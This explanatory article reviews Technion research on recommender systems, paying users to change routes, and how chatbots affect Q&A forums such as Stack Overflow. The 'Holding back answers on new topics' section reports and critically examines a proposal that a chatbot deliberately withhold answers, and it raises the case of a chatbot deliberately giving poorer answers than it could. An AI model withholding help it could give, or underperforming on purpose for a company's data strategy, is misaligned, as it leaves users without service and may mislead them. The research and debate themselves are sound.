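In the first case, both providers usually get enough views without help. But each phase carries about a 3.5% chance that one of them will not, so over 200 phases one will almost certainly leave. After that, half the users get nothing. In the second case, provider 2 needs about ten type 1 users per phase on top of its own audience. With this subsidy, those ten users lose their benefit but the other 90 stay satisfied, compared with about 50 if provider 2 left. In the third case, keeping provider 2 would take about 50 type 1 users per phase and leave only half of all users satisfied, while letting it leave satisfies 90%.

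Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that an algorithm that always keeps every provider, or one that never subsidises any, has linear regret in some cases.

Their algorithm is called Explore, Exploit and Subsidize. For about the first T^(2/3) of the T rounds, it shows each provider often enough to learn about that provider and keep it from leaving. It then estimates what users want, chooses a set of providers to keep, and drops the rest. From then on, it gives users the best matches it can while ensuring that each chosen provider gets its minimum.

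The regret is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, as long as phases are not too long. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in every case. The difficulty arises, for example, when two providers serve the same small audience almost equally well and each needs all of that audience to survive. While the system compares them, it has to keep both by showing one of them to people who do not want it, but if it drops one too soon, it may lose the better provider for good.

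Computing time is a practical obstacle. Choosing the best set of providers can require checking every possible set, and with 20 providers there are more than a million. The version of the algorithm with the best guarantee also becomes impractical when there are many providers and long phases. A faster version has the same regret rate when phases are long but does worse when they are short.

The main simplification is to give the system the number of views each provider needs. Without this number, linear regret is unavoidable. This is a serious limit because a platform would probably have to ask providers for the number, and they would have good reason to exaggerate. Each phase must also have enough users for the system to keep everyone while it explores. If the providers' combined needs are far too high, regret again becomes linear.

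### Paying users to change course

Ben-Porat and Mansour continued to work together after the fellowship. With Michal Moshkovitz of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and Boaz Taitler of the Technion, they wrote *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), which examines a system that cannot choose for its users but can pay them.

The paper's example is a navigation app such as Waze. Drivers want the fastest route, while the app's operator may want them to explore quiet roads or pass a shop that has paid for advertising. The operator can offer coupons or points within a limited budget. The paper models the journey as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a sequence of decisions in which each action earns a reward and affects what happens next. The operator announces its bonuses, and the driver then chooses the plan with the highest total reward.

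One of the paper's numerical examples, retold here as a choice of routes, has these payoffs:

| Route | Driver's benefit | App's benefit | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver's favourite** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Compromise** | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **App's favourite** | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A budget of 1 is too small to get the driver to take the route that is best for the app. The app can instead put the whole bonus on the compromise, which raises the driver's total there to 8, the same as for the driver's own favourite. The model breaks ties in the app's favour, so the driver takes the compromise and the app's benefit rises from 2 to 3.5.

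The main simplifications are that the app has exact information about how much the driver values every option and that the driver plans perfectly. Even so, finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. When chance affects the journey, the app must allocate money in advance to some of the situations that could arise, which is similar to choosing the most valuable items to pack in a bag with a weight limit.

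The paper gives fast approximate algorithms for two kinds of problem. In the first, there are chance events, but each situation can be reached in only one way, so the possible situations form a tree. The smallest bonus that changes a driver's mind leaves the driver no better off, so the algorithm can calculate the bonus for each decision separately, working backwards from the end of the journey. If the algorithm may exceed the budget by a small percentage, its plan is at least as good for the app as the best plan within the original budget.

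The second kind has no chance events, but different routes can lead to the same place. The budget covers a route exactly when it is at least as large as the driver's loss from taking that route. The algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number and discards any route that is worse for both sides than another. Finer rounding brings the result closer to the best possible but takes longer.

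Ben-Porat and colleagues tested this second algorithm on 10,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly, and its results approached the exact answers as the rounding became finer. They used artificial data because the real rewards of apps and users are hard to obtain. The app's rewards were also independent of the user's, so the tests provide little evidence about cases where what helps the app usually hurts the user.

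## The Technion research group and its work on generative AI

Boaz Taitler, who co-wrote the paper on paying users, is a doctoral student with Ben-Porat and came from the Technion's Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering. On a personal website, Taitler describes a particular interest in how machine learning affects society and how people should build and use it to maximise welfare. Taitler is also the most frequent co-author of the papers below on generative AI (AI that produces text or other content). In these papers, the AI is mostly a chatbot that answers questions.

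Two students had completed master's theses with Ben-Porat by 2024, according to the Technion's thesis catalogue. Rotem Torkan's thesis has the same title as the paper on providers who need a minimum audience, and Or Markovetzki's is *Analyzing Envy in Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit*. Gur Keinan, Ben-Porat's co-author on the papers about users who leave, is listed as a master's student in the Technion's notice for a December 2025 seminar, *Strategic Content Creation in the Age of GenAI*, but the notice doesn't name a supervisor. Niv Fono and Sagi Ohayon, who co-wrote papers with Ben-Porat in 2026, use the same Technion campus e-mail domain as Taitler and are probably students too, though their papers don't mention a degree or supervisor.

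Ben-Porat describes the group's aim as "developing both theory and practical tools", but its work on generative AI is mostly theory so far. The Israel Science Foundation supported two of the projects below under grant 3079/24: Taitler and Ben-Porat's *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) and Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat's *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026). Yftah Ziser works at the University of Groningen and NVIDIA Research.

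### How a useful chatbot can leave its users worse off

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 25 minutes, and a narrow bridge, which takes one minute for every 50 drivers on it. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 10 minutes and each journey takes 35.

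The city then opens a short link that lets drivers cross both bridges and avoid both wide roads. A bridge never takes more than 20 minutes, so every driver saves time by choosing it over a wide road. Once all 1,000 do so, each bridge takes 20 minutes and the journey takes 40. No driver gains by going back to an old route alone, because that would now take 45 minutes.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models a population that chooses, in each of a series of rounds, between a chatbot and a question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The chatbot is most useful just after training and gets worse as its information ages. The forum is more useful when more people take part. The company behind the chatbot earns money from its users and pays for each training run, so it has to decide how often to retrain. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

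In the paper's main example, the chatbot is worth 3 to a user just after training and loses half its value each round without further training. The forum is worth 1 to each user if everyone is there and nothing if nobody is. The trap is easiest to see by assuming, as one of the paper's proofs does, that users always pick whichever service was better in the previous round. Everyone starts with the chatbot.

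| Round | Chatbot without retraining | Forum with nobody there | Forum if everyone were there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total over 20 rounds** | 6 | 0 | 20 |

In the first two rounds, users are better off than they would be on a busy forum. By round 3 they are worse off, but the forum is empty and no single user can revive it. The company has no reason to retrain, since it already has every user and training costs money. Over 20 rounds, each user gets 6 instead of 20.

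The theorem proves only that this can happen, and the outcome depends heavily on how users behave. In the paper's version of the example, users are less decisive and some drift back to the forum as the chatbot ages. The company then earns most by training in seven of the 20 rounds, including the first, and its users are better off than they would be without the chatbot. If the company never retrained it, they would be worse off, with a total benefit of about 12 instead of 20. Competition from the forum protects users as long as enough people still use the forum.

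The model also assumes that the forum is passive and that the chatbot gets new information only through training. A chatbot that searches the web would become outdated more slowly, but people would still have to write the answers it finds. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), which cites the Braess paper, concerns the related danger that models can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated material.

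### What a regulator could check

Taitler and Ben-Porat then asked how a regulator could tell whether a chatbot benefits its users. Their regulator knows how much people value each service and when the company retrains, but not how many people use the chatbot. The regulator calculates the lowest and highest total benefit that users could get during the longest gap between two rounds of training, then compares both figures with what users would get from a full forum over the same period.

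If even the lowest figure is at least as high as the forum's, the theorem guarantees that the chatbot benefits users, and a cautious regulator could require this condition. If even the highest figure is below the forum's, users certainly lose during that gap, and a more hands-off regulator could wait for this before intervening.

According to the theorem, a failure on the highest figure also proves that the whole training schedule is harmful. This is too strong as stated, because frequent retraining at other times can make up for one long gap. With the example's numbers, a company that retrained in each of 100 rounds and then paused for 20 would fail the test, although its users would be much better off overall.

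The cautious condition has the opposite problem, in that no schedule in the example can meet it, not even retraining in every round, which is best for users. Without information about market shares, the lowest figure for a round of training is zero, because it is calculated by valuing the chatbot and the forum as if each had no users.

A survey showing that between 90% and 100% of people use the chatbot would raise the lowest figure for a company that retrains every round from 0 to 2.7, well above the forum's 1. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that, when users respond only moderately to differences in quality, an error in the survey shrinks quickly from one round to the next. When users respond sharply and the forum has a tipping point, a small error can change the predicted outcome. In their second example, with no retraining, everyone eventually returns to the forum if the chatbot starts with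 70% of users or fewer, and everyone ends up on the chatbot if it starts with 80% or more.

### Holding back answers on new topics

More frequent training does not help if nobody has discussed the subject in public. In *Selective Response Strategies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a chatbot could sometimes do better by not answering. Suppose a new programming package appears and the chatbot has no data on it. When users take their questions to a forum, they produce answers, corrections and votes that the chatbot can later learn from, and this data is not created if the chatbot answers the questions itself.

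Their example has ten rounds. The forum is always worth 0.5 to a user, and the chatbot's value starts at zero and approaches 1 as data accumulates. One policy is to answer everyone from the start. The alternative is to stay silent for four rounds and answer everyone afterwards. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Round | Users answered by the chatbot: always answering | Users answered by the chatbot: silent at first | Average benefit: always answering | Average benefit: silent at first |
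|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 0% | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| **2** | 8% | 0% | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| **3** | 35% | 0% | 0.478 | 0.500 |
| **4** | 59% | 0% | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| **5** | 71% | 88% | 0.564 | 0.675 |
| **10** | 88% | 92% | 0.672 | 0.722 |

By staying silent, the chatbot has more data by round 5, so it returns with better answers and attracts more users. Over the ten rounds, the company's revenue is about 5% higher and users' total benefit about 8% higher, even though the calculation gives less weight to later revenue. The revenue formula contributes to the company's gain because it squares the chatbot's share of users, which makes a large share disproportionately valuable.

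Taitler and Ben-Porat accept that users get worse service in the short term when the chatbot holds back. In this example, however, users are worse off only in round 4. Before that, the chatbot has so little information that they are better off on the forum, and not answering stops some of them from relying on bad answers.

The example favours the policy in other ways. Everyone who gets no answer goes straight to the forum and receives its full value, even though a reply may take hours. The people who wait may not be the ones who benefit later. The model also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that admits it lacks data from one that deliberately gives a poorer answer than it could. The difference matters because users who get an admission know to look elsewhere, while those who get a poor answer may be misled.

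Taitler and Ben-Porat show that withholding answers can raise revenue while lowering users' welfare, or do the reverse. One reason welfare can fall is that extra data may slightly improve a very bad chatbot, which then draws more people away from a better forum. They calculate a quality threshold a little below the forum's value, 0.37 in the example. A regulator can order the company to withhold answers in a round when its chatbot is below this threshold without reducing users' total benefit, provided the company promises to answer nobody until the chatbot passes it. If the chatbot in the example answered nobody, it would pass the threshold in round 3, so the rule requires fewer than four rounds of silence.

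Competition is a bigger difficulty, because the model assumes a single chatbot, which Taitler and Ben-Porat call unrealistic. If there are several, a user who gets no answer from one can ask another, so a company that withholds answers loses customers while its rivals share any new forum data. They might all gain if they all held back, but perhaps none would go first. A company acting alone therefore has little reason to adopt the policy today, even if the single-chatbot model shows a benefit.

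### Sending difficult questions to a forum

*From Competition to Collaboration* proposes a more direct exchange. The AI company sends a forum questions that its chatbot could not resolve, instead of hoping that disappointed users will go there themselves. The forum decides which to publish. The company gets expert answers to learn from, and the forum gets interesting questions and visitors. Neither side pays or has to reveal how it makes its choices.

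Fono and colleagues simulated 52 weekly rounds using 396,408 real questions from July 2024 to July 2025. About four-fifths of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and the rest came from four other sites in the Stack Exchange network, which cover mathematics, the Ubuntu operating system, English and the typesetting program LaTeX. Each week the simulated company could propose 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50.

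The researchers used three openly available language models, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, to represent the chatbot. They measured a question's value to the company by its *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly, and its value to the forum by how many people had viewed it. The two measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064 on a scale from −1 to 1. A question about connecting a new AI coding tool might score highly on both, but a popular question about memory layout in the Rust language was easy for a model to predict.

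The forum used a program to predict which questions would attract readers, and rejected those that scored below a threshold. The company could propose the questions with the highest perplexity, but it did better when it learned from the forum's past decisions and multiplied each question's perplexity by its estimated chance of acceptance. The table compares each side's benefit with an estimate of what it could get if both shared all their information and chose together.

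| Model and strategy | AI company's share of the ideal | Forum's share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia: highest perplexity** | 49.9% | 30.9% |
| **Pythia: allowing for acceptance** | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| **Llama: highest perplexity** | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| **Llama: allowing for acceptance** | 51.0% | 61.6% |
| **Llama-Instruct: highest perplexity** | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| **Llama-Instruct: allowing for acceptance** | 52.6% | 58.9% |

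Allowing for acceptance helped both sides with every model, giving the company 51–63% of its ideal benefit and the forum 58–70%. Choosing at random gave the forum about 37%, and choosing by perplexity alone gave it less. The percentages are probably underestimates. Finding the true joint optimum is NP-hard, so the researchers compared each side with the best result it got from any of three approximate methods, and a single joint choice might not achieve both results.

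The simulation shows that two parties with different aims can find questions that suit both, but it is much weaker evidence that the exchange would revive a forum. Every question in the data came from an existing Stack Exchange post, so the views were not extra traffic. Readers might respond differently if they knew the questions came from an AI company. The researchers also did not train the models on the answers, so they did not measure any improvement.

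Perplexity is a questionable measure of how much a model could learn from a question. Fono and colleagues assume that badly written questions rarely distort it, but their examples of high-perplexity questions with few views include titles such as "Elasticsearch Match Specified", which are hard to predict partly because they are hard to understand. The three models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, for which different questions may have high perplexity. The calculation adds up the value of each question separately, although two similar questions would compete for the same readers and a model would learn less from them than from two different ones.

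### Forum decline and the case against payment

The need for such an arrangement depends on how badly forums are doing. Fono and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe a sharp decline in participation. Their figure comes from a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues, which found that posts on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within months of ChatGPT's release. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Denis Helic and Tiago Santos, which found that contributions had fallen but the remaining questions had become harder. If people already use forums for the questions that chatbots cannot answer, part of the proposed exchange is happening without any agreement.

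An AI company could instead pay a forum to publish the company's questions, but Fono and colleagues give two reasons against this. People who answer questions for free may resent others profiting from their work, and money may weaken their original motives, such as reputation and a sense of community. A forum that depends on an AI company's money may also start to serve that company's interests.

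Forums have still made deals with AI companies. Taitler and Ben-Porat noted in the Braess paper that Stack Overflow formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and they wrote in their next paper that such platforms often sell their data to AI developers. Licensing existing posts differs from being paid to publish particular questions, because a licence leaves the forum free to choose what appears on its site. The worry about resentment applies to both, because either way the forum earns money from unpaid work.

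The evidence for that worry is indirect, because Fono and colleagues rely partly on experiments about rewarding individuals, whereas a licence pays the forum's owner. They do not claim that every collaboration should avoid money. Their argument is a good reason to study exchanges without payment, but it does not show that licensing has driven contributors away. Paying to license old answers also does not by itself bring in new ones.

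Keinan and Ben-Porat's *Strategic Content Creation in the Age of GenAI* (2025) models creators who decide how good to make their work and whether to let a platform's AI use it. The platform pays those who share their work part of its AI revenue, and the researchers look for payments that lead every creator to share. Because these creators already compete for income, there is less reason to worry that payment will discourage voluntary work.

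### Colleagues and creators who rely on AI

Easy access to AI can also reduce the effort people put into shared work. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove in *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) that a tool can lead a worker to stop making any effort even if it adds almost nothing to that worker's output. In their two-person example, one worker relies on AI to avoid effort, and the value of the joint project falls from 4 to about 3.6.

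In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) study creators whose work improves the AI tools that their competitors use. A creator may then put in less effort and benefit from everyone else's. Giving all the attention to the best item, or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators without a pure Nash equilibrium.

Ohayon and colleagues propose reserving a fixed maximum share of attention for each creator and awarding it in proportion to the quality of that creator's own work. The platform fills any remaining space with other material. As with the empty slots in Ben-Porat's doctoral work, the platform gains stability by withholding some of the attention it could give to creators. They prove that there is always an equilibrium at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium, although finding the shares that maximise total quality is NP-hard.

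Creators may still settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose two creators can each earn up to half the attention, and hard work costs 0.3. If both work hard, each produces quality of 1 and gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If only one works hard, that creator produces quality of 0.5 and loses 0.05, while the idle creator gets nothing. Both working hard and both staying idle are therefore equilibria. The platform's calculation assumes the better one, so the platform would also need a way to convince each creator that the other will work hard.
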